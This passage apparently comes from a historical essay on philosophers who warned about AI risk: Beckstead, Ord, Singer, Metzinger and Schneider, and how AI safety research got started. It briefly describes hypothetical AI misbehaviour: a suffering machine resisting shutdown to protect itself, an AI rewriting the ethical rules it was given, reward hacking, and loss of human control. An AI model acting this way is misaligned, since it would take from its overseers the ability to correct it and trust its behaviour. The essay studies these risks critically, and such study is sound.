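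Beckstead's claim covers any lasting change in humanity's course, whereas Bostrom's calculation and Parfit's comparison were mostly about extinction. If humanity survives but its institutions leave everyone 1 per cent worse off for ten million years, the loss equals 100,000 years of human history. Beckstead also distinguished the immediate benefits of an action from its ripple effects, and broad efforts to improve the future from targeted ones. Paying for a girl's schooling benefits her, but may also benefit people she later teaches or employs. The thesis therefore doesn't favour AI safety over schools without a further argument about which does more to change humanity's course.

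The dissertation deals with two main kinds of objection. One comes from population ethics, the study of how to value outcomes that contain different numbers of people. Someone who thinks "extra" people count for less, or not at all, will find the far future much less important. One reply is that choices about the future usually change who exists, as with the woman who waits two months. This helps against the view that only harm to particular people matters, but does little against the view that it matters how well future people live, whoever they are, but not how many there are.

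The other objection is about long shots. Beckstead admitted that he was asking people to prefer a tiny chance of preventing an enormous loss to a high chance of doing something very good. In extreme cases that can look irrational, as when Pascal hands over his wallet in Bostrom's dialogue. But refusing all long shots also causes problems. For example, a person who ignores any chance below one in a million would skip each of a million precautions that together prevent a disaster. Beckstead concluded that people's ethical beliefs about such cases are inconsistent and need more work, so a reader may accept his reasoning and still not feel obliged to act on it without limit.

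In *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk*, an earlier outline of the dissertation, Beckstead acknowledged that the case for prioritizing existential risk depends heavily on its premises. Reducing that risk becomes the top global priority if people should add up value across lives and treat a small chance of a large good as worth the same as a certainty of a smaller one. If those conditions weaken significantly, health in poor countries becomes more pressing. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, nevertheless credited Beckstead with relying on somewhat broader assumptions than Bostrom's utilitarian ones, and tried to broaden them further.

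William MacAskill later pointed out that the value of avoiding extinction now depends on what happens afterwards. If there is a 10 per cent chance of extinction in every century for ever, humanity can expect to survive about nine more centuries. Removing this century's risk entirely raises that to ten, a gain of only one century. Beckstead's figure of a 1 per cent chance of surviving for a billion years is possible only if the risk falls to almost nothing. The case for making extinction prevention the top priority therefore needs an unusually dangerous period followed by an unusually safe one, as Parfit believed, and is weaker if later centuries are also expected to be dangerous.

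### What Beckstead and Ord told the British government

In 2014 the annual report of the government's Chief Scientific Adviser was on innovation and risk, and a chapter in it gave Beckstead and Ord a chance to put the subject to ministers. *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies* (Beckstead and Ord 2014) discussed engineered diseases and AI, and included a page by Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh on attempts to alter the climate.

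They first argued that new technology is a greater danger than nature. Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries. If natural disasters had a one in 500 chance of destroying us each century, our chance of lasting this long would have been under 2 per cent, so the natural risk is probably lower. This argument has a problem described in Bostrom's *Anthropic Shadow*, which is that nobody would be here to notice if our ancestors had died out. Their other evidence, that a typical mammal species lasts 2.2 million years, is better because human observers would exist whether or not other mammals lasted.

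The part on AI takes up less than two pages and is mainly about what AI researchers thought. In 2012, Vincent Müller and Bostrom had asked the hundred most-cited of them about machines that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and 29 replied. The median respondent gave a 50 per cent chance of such machines by 2050 and an 8 per cent chance that the result would be an existential catastrophe.

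Beckstead and Ord told readers not to take these figures at face value. The researchers were experts in building AI, not in forecasting its effects, and past predictions about the field had a mixed record. The figures were expressions of personal confidence, and the people who replied might not represent the rest. This last problem may be less serious than it looks. Even if all 71 who did not reply saw no chance of catastrophe, and the 29 who did averaged 8 per cent, the average for the whole hundred would be about 2.3 per cent, which is still high for a risk of extinction.

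Beckstead and Ord contrasted the survey with a February 2009 meeting of about twenty leading AI researchers, convened by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main professional society. A group at the meeting was sceptical about an intelligence explosion and about any large-scale loss of control, and recommended telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely. Beckstead and Ord complained that the group gave no reasons and had invited nobody who was worried. They added that Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the field's most widely used textbook, had begun to speak publicly of AI as a possible existential risk.

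This complaint is fair and follows the reasoning of Ord's 2008 paper, since readers can't judge how likely a report is to be flawed if it gives no argument. But a lack of reassurance is not evidence of danger, and Beckstead and Ord concluded only that nobody could rule out a genuine risk. They thought this justified deeper investigation and a place for long-term AI risk in the government's forward planning. They did not argue that catastrophe was likely or ask ministers to spend money on AI before anything else.

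Their introduction warned that rapid progress in AI could give a single country a decisive strategic advantage, whereas in Bostrom's book the machine may gain that advantage for itself. A minister worried about another country gaining it might conclude that Britain should build the machine sooner.

MacAskill was more cautious in public. He had founded Giving What We Can with Ord, and by 2014 he worked at Oxford's Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics. That September he signed a policy brief, *Unprecedented Technological Risks*, with Beckstead, Bostrom and four others. They argued that markets and politics had left extreme technological risks underregulated, and proposed some policies. His signature shows that he thought the risks deserved attention, but a brief with seven signatories reveals little about his own view of AI.

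By 2020 MacAskill had examined whether we live at the hinge of history and doubted part of the case. He points out that Parfit asserted the claim in print without arguing for it. He distinguishes two reasons someone might give for it. One is that technology has temporarily made extinction unusually likely. The other, which he associates with Bostrom and Yudkowsky, is that the first superintelligence may fix the values that govern the rest of the future.

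MacAskill found some strong arguments that this century is unusually influential but thought it quite unlikely to be the most influential ever. He argued that money invested at 5 per cent above inflation grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years, and that later people will probably know more about how to spend it. Someone who cares about the distant future might therefore do better to save than to spend on AI safety now. This assumes that the money, and somebody who shares the donor's aims, will survive for 200 years, which a high risk of extinction would put in doubt.

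### Singer and the machines that replace us

Peter Singer was by far the most famous of the five. He had argued since the 1970s that people who can afford luxuries should be saving the lives of the poor, and he inspired much of the effective altruism movement. In August 2013 he published *Preventing human extinction* with Beckstead and Matt Wage. They began with asteroids, putting the chance that one large enough to cause extinction would hit Earth this century at about one in a million. They then discussed engineered disease, nuclear war, extreme climate change and "dangerous future technologies", which is the closest the essay comes to mentioning AI.

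They argued that a small risk does not justify inaction, since nobody would ignore a one in 1,000 chance of a nuclear meltdown. To show how much would be lost through extinction, they used the eruption of the Toba volcano about 70,000 years ago, which many scientists think nearly wiped out our ancestors. If it had wiped them out, the suffering of the people it killed would have been trivial compared with the loss of the roughly 3,000 generations and 100 billion people who have lived since.

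Beckstead and colleagues also argued against the view that nobody benefits from being born. Most people agree that it is bad to bring a child into a short life of pain. If existence can harm people but cannot benefit them, they argued, then having any child is wrong, because there is always some risk of a bad life and no possible benefit to the child to outweigh it. This argument overlooks the parents' own interest in having children, which might outweigh a small risk to the child. Someone can therefore deny that being born is a benefit without concluding that everyone should stop having children. But they still need to explain why a miserable life should count against creating a person when a happy one does not count in favour.

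The essay proposed investigation as a reasonable first step. It explicitly left open how preventing extinction ranks against helping the global poor.

Two years later, Singer wrote about AI by name in *The Most Good You Can Do* (2015). He observed that the evolution of human intelligence was bad for chimpanzees but may have been good overall, and he thought the same could be true of machine intelligence. In his view, the replacement of people by conscious machines would not in itself be a catastrophe, and even the killing of every living human would be a very small part of the loss that Parfit and Bostrom feared. He cared less about whether AI would be friendly to humans than about whether it would promote the wellbeing of all sentient beings.

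He was following Parfit's comparison to its conclusion. If extinction is bad almost entirely because it prevents future good lives, then machines that live such lives would remove nearly all of what makes it bad. Many readers will reject this, which is evidence that they care about something besides the number of good lives. Mogensen describes one possibility in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*. Some philosophers hold that people should preserve valuable things that already exist, such as cathedrals, forests and humanity itself. On that view, replacement by machines would be a loss however happy the machines were. But this reason for preventing extinction does not grow with the number of future people, so it gives much weaker support to the claim that AI risk outranks everything else.

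Singer said little about what anyone should do. In an interview about the book, he said that astronomers could search for asteroids and engineers could plan to deflect them, but that it was very hard to see, "at this stage", how to reduce the risk of an AI takeover. This was a reasonable comment on the state of the research in 2015. He was addressing only whether money would help, so a person could agree with him and still want somebody to look for a method.

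### Malaria nets or machine minds

Singer's doubts grew as extinction became more prominent among effective altruists. Oxford Political Review (2019) quotes him as saying that the chances of extinction were "obviously" relatively small. He found it hard to weigh a small probability of extinction against a high probability of helping "concrete people". In *Peter Singer on being provocative, EA, how his moral views have changed*, an interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he said he was troubled by extinction risk becoming the movement's public face. He suspected that only a narrow group would ever respond to it, whereas global poverty and animal suffering could appeal to many more.

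These objections are separate, and the first is about where money does more good. Suppose a malaria charity saves a life for $5,000, so a million dollars saves 200 people. A million dollars of research on AI safety saves as many living people in expectation if it lowers the chance of extinction by about one in 35 million. If all of the 10¹⁴ future lives above count equally, a reduction of one in 500 billion is enough. Nobody in 2015 could tell whether a research project reduced the risk by either amount, or whether it did harm instead. The charity could count its nets and measure how many children fell ill, and a donor who distrusts guesses has a good reason to prefer it.

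The article in Oxford Political Review replied that the risk from AI was no longer small, citing the survey by Müller and Bostrom. Beckstead and Ord had already given four reasons not to take that survey at face value. Even if the risk is large, it doesn't follow that a donor can reduce it. The better reply, made in the 2013 essay, is that hardly anyone had yet studied how to reduce these risks, so the first investigations were cheap and might teach a lot. This argument supports funding a modest number of researchers, in line with Chalmers's figure of a hundred, but not moving most charitable money to AI risk.

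Singer's second objection, about public appeal, is a prediction that can be roughly checked against the pledges to Giving What We Can. Hachette Book Group's biography of Ord puts the total at over $1.5 billion, and 80,000 Hours' introduction to a later interview with him puts it at over $3 billion. The society evidently did not collapse when its founders turned to extinction risk. But these are promises to give from a lifetime's income, and members may choose whichever charities they consider most effective, so the totals do not show how much reached the poor. Nor do they show how many people the talk of extinction put off.

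*Democratising Risk* raises a different worry about the whole approach. It criticises what it calls a techno-utopian view of the future, in which humanity has an overwhelming duty to secure an enormous amount of value through advanced technology, and this duty may justify exceptional actions. It acknowledges that not every publication accepts all of this. Beckstead and Ord's chapter asks for research and planning, which are far from exceptional actions, but the calculation based on 10¹⁴ lives sets no limit on the actions it could justify.

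Parfit argued for both causes and never treated them as rivals. In his 2015 talk to Giving What We Can, he called the present the most critical part of human history, and he also said that relieving the suffering and early deaths of the poorest was the greatest moral problem rich people were likely to face. In the last volume of *On What Matters*, Parfit (2017) wrote that the rich should transfer at least a tenth of what they inherit or earn to the poorest people, who have a stronger moral claim to it. A few lines later he wrote that what now matters most is how we respond to risks to humanity's survival.

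These positions are compatible if the tenth is a debt to the poor and the rest of a person's money and time can go to other things. Someone who owes money to a neighbour should pay it even if a research institute could use it better. Putting the claim of the poor first answers much of the objection that AI diverts money from them, though it doesn't tell a government or a foundation how to divide its budget. Parfit planned to say more about poverty and extinction in a fourth volume but died before he could write it.

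### One in six

Ord went further than the other four in quantifying the danger. In *The Precipice* (March 2020) he put the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years at about one in six, and the chance of one caused by AI at about one in ten. EA Crux Project's *Toby Ord* lists his estimates as one in 1,000 for nuclear war and less than one in 10,000 for all natural risks combined. He therefore considered AI a hundred times as dangerous as nuclear war, the threat in Parfit's example. He also thought the danger would pass if humanity acted wisely, and the argument for giving it priority depends on this.

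Ord's 2014 comments to the government about AI researchers' estimates also apply to his own figures, which record one person's confidence. They are useful mainly for showing what he believed and roughly how he thought the dangers compared, so that critics could say which figure they would change.

Ord helped to found effective altruism, a movement whose members aim to do the most good they can. In 2023, the year after the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had championed the movement, he warned in an interview with 80,000 Hours against pushing that aim to its limit. He still works on extinction risks and the large questions facing humanity.

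## Thomas Metzinger and Susan Schneider: warnings about conscious machines

The philosophers of mind Thomas Metzinger, of the University of Mainz, and Susan Schneider, an American, asked whether machines could have experiences. Metzinger feared that people would build machines that suffer. Schneider feared that people who uploaded their minds to computers would die in the process, and doubted that anyone could tell whether a superintelligence was conscious.

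It is debatable whether Metzinger and Schneider belong among the people who warned about AI risk. Metzinger worried mainly that humans might harm machines, whereas Bostrom and Price were concerned about the danger to humans. He fits if AI risk includes harm to machines, since he thought conscious machines might one day outnumber people. Schneider fits less easily, because uploading would harm people who had chosen it. Both also worried about losing control of AI, though neither made that their main focus.

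### The self as a model

In *Being No One* (2003), Metzinger argued that nobody has ever had a self, if a self is an inner thing that does a person's thinking and feeling. In his account, the brain combines information about the body, feelings and thoughts into a single model, which it uses to control the whole organism. People cannot notice that it is a model, so they take it to be who they are. Metzinger calls this feature of the model transparency, and compares it to a window that people look through but never at.

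The rubber-hand illusion shows how this can work. An experimenter strokes a volunteer's hidden hand with a brush while stroking a visible rubber hand in time with it. After a minute or two, many volunteers feel that the rubber hand is theirs. The feeling of ownership follows the brain's model of the body, even when the model is wrong.

Metzinger presented the theory to general readers in *The Ego Tunnel* (2009), which *Artificial Suffering* (Metzinger 2021) cites as an early example of his warnings about conscious machines. The theory does not require the model to run on nerve cells. A robot also needs a model of its own body to move around, and if that model were conscious and transparent, the robot would feel that it was somebody. The theory does not explain what would make the model conscious, and Metzinger admits that there is no good theory of consciousness yet.

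In January 2015 the website Edge published nearly 200 essays on machines that think. Its question mentioned Bostrom's superintelligence and Martin Rees's warnings, according to Bensinger (2015), in *What to think about machines that think*. Metzinger (2015), in *What If They Need To Suffer?*, listed four conditions that a system must meet before it can suffer:

- It is conscious. People in dreamless sleep do not suffer.
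- It has a conscious model of itself, so it experiences the suffering as its own.
- The model includes negative states, which the system wants to end.
- The model is transparent, so the system cannot step back and see its pain as only a representation.

Metzinger claims that each condition is necessary, so a machine that fails any of them cannot suffer. He leaves open whether the four together are enough, but since they might be, he thinks people should give moral consideration to any machine that meets them all. He was "strictly against even risking" the creation of such a machine.

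None of the conditions requires much intelligence. On Metzinger's account, a simple robot could suffer intensely, whereas Bostrom's argument is about a machine that can outwit everyone. Pain makes animals learn, and Metzinger thought a company might build machines that suffer if they learned faster and were therefore more profitable.

### From a norm to a moratorium

Metzinger (2013) proposed that nobody should create, or even risk creating, conscious suffering in artificial agents without good reasons. He asked readers to imagine sitting on an ethics committee that receives a grant application from scientists who want to breed cognitively disabled infants for urgent research. Most people would refuse at once. Metzinger thought the first conscious machines would be like these infants because early versions would have all kinds of defects.

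The example shows that scientific curiosity is a poor reason to create a being one expects to harm. It is less useful as evidence that early machines would suffer, because a disabled child may be happy, and much of the committee's horror is at the use of children as research material.

Metzinger took the proposal to the European Parliament in a 2017 lecture, and then in a charter published in *Should We Fear Artificial Intelligence?* (2018). He gave the full argument in his 2021 paper:

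1. People should never risk increasing the total amount of suffering in the universe without very good reasons.
2. Conscious machines might cause an "explosion" of suffering that would be enormous and impossible to reverse.
3. Nobody can calculate this risk, because there is no good theory of consciousness, or of suffering that would apply to machines. It is unethical to run an incalculable risk of this size.

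Metzinger concludes that there should be a global ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks producing it. The ban could end earlier or last longer, depending on what people learn in the meantime. He also wants funding for research into what suffering is. Like Price, he bases his argument on the size of the possible disaster, and he does not claim that the explosion is likely. He writes that there may still be no conscious machines many centuries from now.

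For the first premise, Metzinger assumes that preventing suffering matters more than increasing happiness, and that almost all conscious people experience more suffering than joy over their lives. In a separate essay on suffering, he describes a pilot study in which a vibration interrupted participants during the day, and they had to say whether they would take the moment just before it into a life after death. On average they rejected 69 per cent of the moments.

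This is weak evidence that life is mostly suffering. Someone waiting for a bus may not want to relive the moment, even if they aren't in distress. A reader who thinks most human lives are good has less reason to expect most machine lives to be bad, and more reason to count the loss of happy machines against a ban.

The disagreement matters a great deal for Bostrom's calculations. His largest estimate of the lives that extinction would prevent, about 10⁵², consists of minds running on computers. If those minds suffered more than they enjoyed, creating them would be a catastrophe. Metzinger's argument is a reason to find out whether they would before anyone creates them.

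### What the ban would cover

The most serious problem with the ban comes from Metzinger's third premise. If nobody knows what makes a system conscious, nobody knows which research risks creating a conscious one. On a narrow reading, the ban applies only to researchers who believe they might create a conscious system, so a company that regards its systems as ordinary software could carry on, though it might be running the same risk. On a broad reading, the ban covers a large part of AI research, since hardly anyone can rule consciousness out.

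According to the introduction to Metzinger's popular essay *Why we should worry about computer suffering*, he wants a ban on all AI research until people can be sure that machines will not suffer. He proposed far less in 2021, but the broad reading leads to such a ban. In the paper he suggests the clearer rule that nobody should intentionally create an artificial conscious self, however rudimentary. To enforce it, inspectors would still have to know which robots had conscious models of themselves.

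Engineers might avoid the problem by building conscious machines that cannot suffer. Agarwal and Edelman (2020) suggested that a machine could keep a model of itself and still avoid damage while knowing that the model was only a model, so it would not meet Metzinger's condition of transparency. Alternatively, a machine might identify only with awareness itself, while the processes that steer it away from damage run in the background, much as a heartbeat does.

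Metzinger welcomed both ideas and used them in his paper. But Agarwal and Edelman pointed out that the first design would need extra computation, and that companies tend to adopt the more effective technology even when it has serious ethical flaws. *On the ethics of constructing conscious AI* (2023) raises a more basic doubt about whether anything could regulate behaviour as suffering does without being felt as suffering. If nothing could, developers would have to choose between machines that suffer and machines without that kind of control.

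### When suffering machines become dangerous

Metzinger also described how artificial suffering might lead to a loss of control. A machine that suffers and can understand others' feelings might come to see suffering as a moral problem. It might then assert its own dignity and conclude that it owes no respect to people who refuse to respect it. It would see protecting its own existence as a duty and resist being switched off for that reason, whereas Bostrom's machine resists because it needs to exist to achieve its goals. Metzinger added that the machine would be just as dangerous if it were mistaken about its dignity.

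Each step is speculative, and the move from suffering to morality is especially doubtful, since many animals suffer without developing anything like a moral code. The scenario is useful mainly because it shows that teaching ethics to a machine might not make it safe for people.

Metzinger served on the European Commission's expert group on AI from 2018 to 2020, and says he tried to get such long-term risks into official guidance. By his account, the group removed an intelligence explosion, artificial suffering, and machines that make their own moral judgements from its final documents after a short discussion. He blamed industry lobbyists, who he thought saw these subjects as a threat to their marketing, and said many other members did not see why such uncertain risks mattered. The best reason to count him among the people who warned about AI risk is that he treated superintelligence and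 artificial suffering as related problems.

### Would the upload be you?

Schneider came to AI through the question of what makes someone the same person over time. In 2009 she edited *Science Fiction and Philosophy*, which includes Plato's allegory of the cave and an essay by Chalmers on *The Matrix*. According to the University of Pennsylvania's account of the book, her own chapter, "Mindscan", is about whether the theory that the mind is essentially a program running on the brain supports the case for radically enhancing the brain.

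Schneider later put the problem to a wider audience in *The Future of the Mind*. She asks at what point you would stop being you if you added a microchip to your brain to improve your memory, then another to connect you to the internet, and kept adding more for years. The 2016 edition of her anthology placed this question beside Chalmers's argument for superintelligence.

In *Metaphysics of Uploading* (2012), their contribution to the symposium on Chalmers, Schneider and Corabi were pessimistic about a person surviving a scan that destroys the brain and sends its pattern to a computer. In later work, they replied to Chalmers's objections and argued that replacing the brain gradually, which he considered the safest method, raises the same issues.

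Schneider made the case in a New York Times essay on 2 March 2014 about *Her*, a film in which a man falls in love with Samantha, a computer program. *Response to Susan Schneider's The Philosophy of 'Her'* (Wiley, 2014) sets out the steps of her argument and disputes them. Schneider first asks whether Samantha is conscious. She reasons that each person knows they are conscious and infers that other people are because their brains are similar. Samantha has no such brain, so nobody could be certain that she is conscious.

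Then Schneider supposes that Theodore uploads his mind. Physical objects move through space along a continuous path, but his mind would jump from his skull to a computer. The computer could send copies to several machines, and one man cannot be in several places at once. The scanner might also leave his brain intact. Theodore would then still be sitting there, and the upload would plainly be someone else. She concludes that people can upload only copies of themselves.

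Wiley replied that a mind is a pattern of information, which does not need to follow a path through space. If someone copies a half-finished chess game onto two new boards, both games continue the original equally. Similarly, he thought, the Theodore in the chair and the Theodore in the computer would have an equal claim to being Theodore.

The comparison works for chess because a chess game has no interests. If the scan left Theodore alive and a technician killed him an hour later, he would have good reason to object, even if his copy was thriving. A scan that destroys his brain immediately differs mainly in that he has no time to object. Wiley could reply that the copy is also Theodore, so he loses only an hour of memories, but few people in Theodore's position would find that reassuring.

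Schneider's claim about consciousness is less secure. Wiley quotes her as writing that "to upload your brain to a computer would be to forfeit your consciousness", but her argument about Samantha shows only that nobody could be sure. She was more careful in a later Nautilus interview, *Would you have any cosmetic neurology done*, saying that an uploaded mind may not be conscious if programs like Samantha are not. If they are, an upload may be conscious too, but nothing guarantees that it is you.

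Philosophers still disagree about gradual replacement of the brain. Wiley and Koene (2015) rejected the common view that people would survive gradual replacement but not scanning and copying. Weber defended that view against them in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* as a reasonable middle position.

### A superintelligence nobody can read

Schneider accepted much of Bostrom's case that machines could surpass people. In *How Philosophy of Mind Can Shape the Future*, Schneider and Mandik (2018) cite his point that neurons are slow, and add that human attention can hold only about seven items at a time. A computer would not have that limit, but it might be harder to recognise as conscious.

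In an interview with Naff, *Mind & Self in the Transhumanist Age*, Schneider said that a machine that behaved like Samantha would at least be a candidate for consciousness. Systems that lack human traits and behave in ways that make no sense to us, perhaps because their thinking is far more sophisticated, are harder to judge. We would have neither a similar brain nor familiar behaviour to go by. Such systems might be conscious in a way nobody recognises, or might have no experiences at all. If they had none and replaced people, the result would be the empty civilisation that Bostrom counted as an existential catastrophe.

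She was also pessimistic about controlling AI. She told Naff that an AI might rewrite the ethical rules its makers had given it, that she doubted anyone could design benevolent AI effectively, and that she could not see why a superintelligence would need people. These remarks place her closer to Bostrom than her papers on uploading do, but her only argument for them was that a machine might change itself. Bostrom had explained why an agent would usually want to keep its goals, so a machine that really had good goals might be less likely to discard them than she feared.

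### What they asked people to do

Bostrom, Chalmers and Price mostly asked people to think about the danger, which they could do without claiming to know what should happen next. In *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously*, Bostrom gave a substantial probability to machines outsmarting humans within 50 years, and concluded only that this deserved "serious attention". Chalmers wanted perhaps a hundred researchers on the subject, and Price wanted scholars to stop treating it as science fiction.

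Metzinger wanted governments to stop a whole line of research, which requires more justification. His ban would also block emulating or enhancing human brains, the route Chalmers thought safest. If Chalmers was right that an emulated brain would be conscious, it would have a human model of itself and a human capacity for pain. Emulation might therefore be among the worst methods for the machines, even if it were the safest for people.

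Schneider asked for less than Metzinger. She wanted philosophers and scientists to develop criteria for recognising consciousness in machines, and thought decisions about changing the mind should belong to both individuals and the wider culture. She told Naff, "You can't have a global ban on AI." Metzinger's ban is narrower than that, and rival states would have less reason to break it if unconscious machines could do the same work. But if suffering machines learned faster, those states would have the same reason to race that the West Point cadets gave Chalmers.

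### Machine suffering in 2025 and 2026

Nobody has yet settled whether any machine meets the first of Metzinger's conditions, consciousness. Chalmers told Hayes in 2026 that most specialists believe current systems are not conscious. If they are right, a chatbot that writes about its pain is not suffering. Metzinger gave this uncertainty as his reason for a ban, so neither side can claim that events have proved it right.

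Critics were still responding to his proposal shortly before then. *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) calls his argument unsound and says it rests on a category error. The paper describes him as predicting an explosion of "human-like" suffering, but Metzinger had written that machine suffering might be completely alien to human brains and that conscious machines might never exist.

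*Operationalizing the Metzinger Moratorium* appeared on LessWrong in November 2025. Its author, who had been corresponding with Metzinger, worried that engineers might have to build systems that work just like suffering ones to make them robust. That would make a ban based on researchers' intentions even harder to apply. The post shows that the idea still has readers, but it is little evidence of influence on governments or AI companies.

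Schneider's work has had more influence on debates about uploading and personal identity. Philosophers who cite her paper with Corabi write mostly about whether a person survives uploading. Her argument about Samantha bears more directly on machine suffering, because anyone asking whether a machine is in pain must first decide what its behaviour can prove.

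## Whether the philosophers' standing changed who took part

Metzinger's essay on suffering machines appeared in January 2015, when AI risk was suddenly in the news. That month, leading AI scientists signed an open letter about keeping their systems safe, and Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, promised $10 million for research. Price had hoped in 2012 that the reputation of Cambridge and its supporters would counter ridicule. Less than three years later he attended a conference with Musk and the founders of the AI company DeepMind, so his plan appeared to have worked.

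But AI had also improved in those years, and rich and famous people had begun to talk about the danger, so the philosophers may deserve little of the credit. Their standing could have helped by getting the subject a hearing in journals and newspapers, attracting money, making it safer for others to join, and supplying arguments that AI scientists could use in their own work.

### From spring 2014 to summer 2015

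In spring 2014 the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek wrote an article on AI risk with Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) lists the article among the milestones of those years and notes that it drew a lot of attention. In May Tegmark and others founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a volunteer-run group in Boston. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in July with a recommendation from Russell. Musk recommended the book on Twitter in August and wrote that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, told an online audience in January 2015 that superintelligence worried him, and recommended the book two months later.

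The Future of Life Institute (FLI) held a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. FLI's *The Future of AI* (2015) lists about 75 participants, including Russell, Musk, Google's top lawyer and the three founders of DeepMind, which Google had bought a year earlier. At least four were academic philosophers: Bostrom, Price, Toby Ord and James Moor of Dartmouth College, a pioneer of computer ethics. The organisers kept journalists out, and FLI's *AI conference* (2015) describes rules against sharing a speaker's remarks without permission. Most speakers later posted their talks, but the conversations stayed private, so outsiders can't check who changed whose mind there.

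Russell drafted the open letter that month and signed it first, according to Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015). CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reported on 11 January that over 70 people had signed, including all three of the Cambridge centre's founders. The letter had nearly 7,000 signatures by the time a professional magazine printed it as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015).

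*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, published by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), is mildly worded. It recommends "expanded research aimed at ensuring that increasingly capable AI systems are robust and beneficial" and states that AI systems must do what people want. It mentions "potential pitfalls", but not superintelligence or human extinction. FLI names about 85 prominent signatories. Four were philosophers by profession: Bostrom, Price, Ord and Vincent Müller, who had run the survey of AI researchers with Bostrom. About half of the 85 had been in Puerto Rico. Three of the most eminent AI researchers, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, signed but do not appear on the list of participants.

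Musk announced his gift on 15 January. Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015) quotes his reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". FLI then invited applications. Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* reports that FLI chose 37 projects, including a $136,000 study of how to keep AI weapons under human control. FLI set aside another $1.5 million for a centre that Oxford and Cambridge would run. Oxford University's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) describes a £1 million grant to Bostrom's institute and CSER. Oxford expected the grant to make Bostrom's institute the largest in the world working on the problem.

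### Headlines and donors

The symposium on Chalmers's paper is the best evidence that the philosophers' standing got the subject a hearing. A journal would be unlikely to fill two issues with replies to a blog post making the same argument. Price's Cambridge chair probably also helped him get into the New York Times, though no editor has said so.

By 2014, however, better-known people were getting the headlines. No philosopher signed the physicists' article. The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk spends $10 million to stop robot uprising* (2015) presented Musk as the latest of several public intellectuals to warn about AI. Musk and Gates had recommended Bostrom's book to far more people than usually read philosophy, so Bostrom may have gained as much from their publicity as they did from his credibility.

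The donors did not need a philosopher to convince them that the danger was real. Jaan Tallinn was already alarmed when Price met him. Besides CSER, he supported the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had no university backing. According to CSER (2015), he also paid for the Puerto Rico conference.

Musk is a harder case. He had praised Bostrom's book five months before his gift and was an adviser to CSER, so philosophers had some influence on him. But he said publicly that he gave because AI researchers were worried. That cannot be the whole reason, because he had been calling AI probably the biggest threat to human existence since the previous autumn. He may have cited the researchers because he thought the public would trust them more than a philosopher.

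A university's name probably did more to attract institutional money. The Leverhulme Trust, which mainly funds academic research, would have been much less likely to give £10 million to a group of volunteers than to Price's second Cambridge centre. Most of the money in Musk's programme went to technical research, so the philosophers' institutes received only a small share.

### Whether it became safe to join

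Russell's case best supports the idea that respectable company made it easier to speak about AI risk. GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014) already describes him as a member of CSER's advisory board, five months before Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared. Coefficient Giving's *Stuart Russell, Professor of Computer Science and Smith-Zadeh Professor in Engineering* (2014) lists the topics of that conversation, which included the risks from superintelligent systems and attitudes among AI researchers. Bostrom's book therefore cannot have first interested him in the subject. CSER gave him colleagues to discuss it with, but he had also co-written the standard AI textbook and could risk looking eccentric.

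Steve Omohundro's experience suggests a wider change. Some of his first listeners screamed at him, but in 2015 he was on the same list as Hinton and several past presidents of the field's main professional society.

The letter overstates that change, though, because it was easy to sign. Oren Etzioni, who mocked the fear of superintelligence, signed it, and so did LeCun, who has long dismissed such fears. By 2015 an AI researcher could call for safe AI without professional risk, but the signatures do not show that the same was true of saying AI might kill everyone.

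Later accounts suggest that this was still risky. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) calls AI safety a nascent research community "despite recent high-profile endorsements" from Russell and Bostrom, and notes that it had no conference of its own, only workshops and panels at larger ones. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says until quite recently most academics considered the people working on existential risk "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, a researcher at Harvard, compares the suspicion they faced to what people feel towards someone trying to convert them to a religion.

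These are only two people's impressions, but they come from inside university computer science, where Price's counterweight should have had the most effect. If they are right, the philosophers' standing helped protect the reputations of a few senior scientists but did much less to help doctoral students find supervisors.

### Arguments that AI scientists could use

AI scientists did take up the philosophers' worries. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces AI safety to Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and argues that a paper called "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" turned their concerns into five technical problems:

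- Negative side effects: a system damages things that its objective leaves out.
- Reward hacking: a system scores well without doing what its makers wanted, like the smile-making machine in Bostrom's talk.
- Scalable oversight: people must supervise a system although they can check only a little of what it does.
- Safe exploration: a system has to try new things in order to learn, and some of them are dangerous.
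- Robustness to distributional shift: a system meets situations unlike those it trained on.

Researchers can run experiments on all five problems with ordinary programs, which made the subject much easier to study in a computer science department. But this is also a reason to doubt that the philosophers were essential, because engineers would have run into these problems sooner or later without hearing of superintelligence.

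Many of the arguments were not the philosophers' own, either. Good was a mathematician and Omohundro a computer scientist. Shane Legg wrote his doctoral thesis on theoretical models of superintelligent machines before co-founding DeepMind. Russell came to his main idea on the Paris Metro in the winter of 2014, while listening to a choral piece he was on his way to rehearse. According to *AI and Uncertainty*, he realised that AI should support moments like that one, which nobody could write down as an objective for a machine. Bostrom had a similar worry about writing out human values in code, but nothing in the account suggests that Russell took the idea from him.

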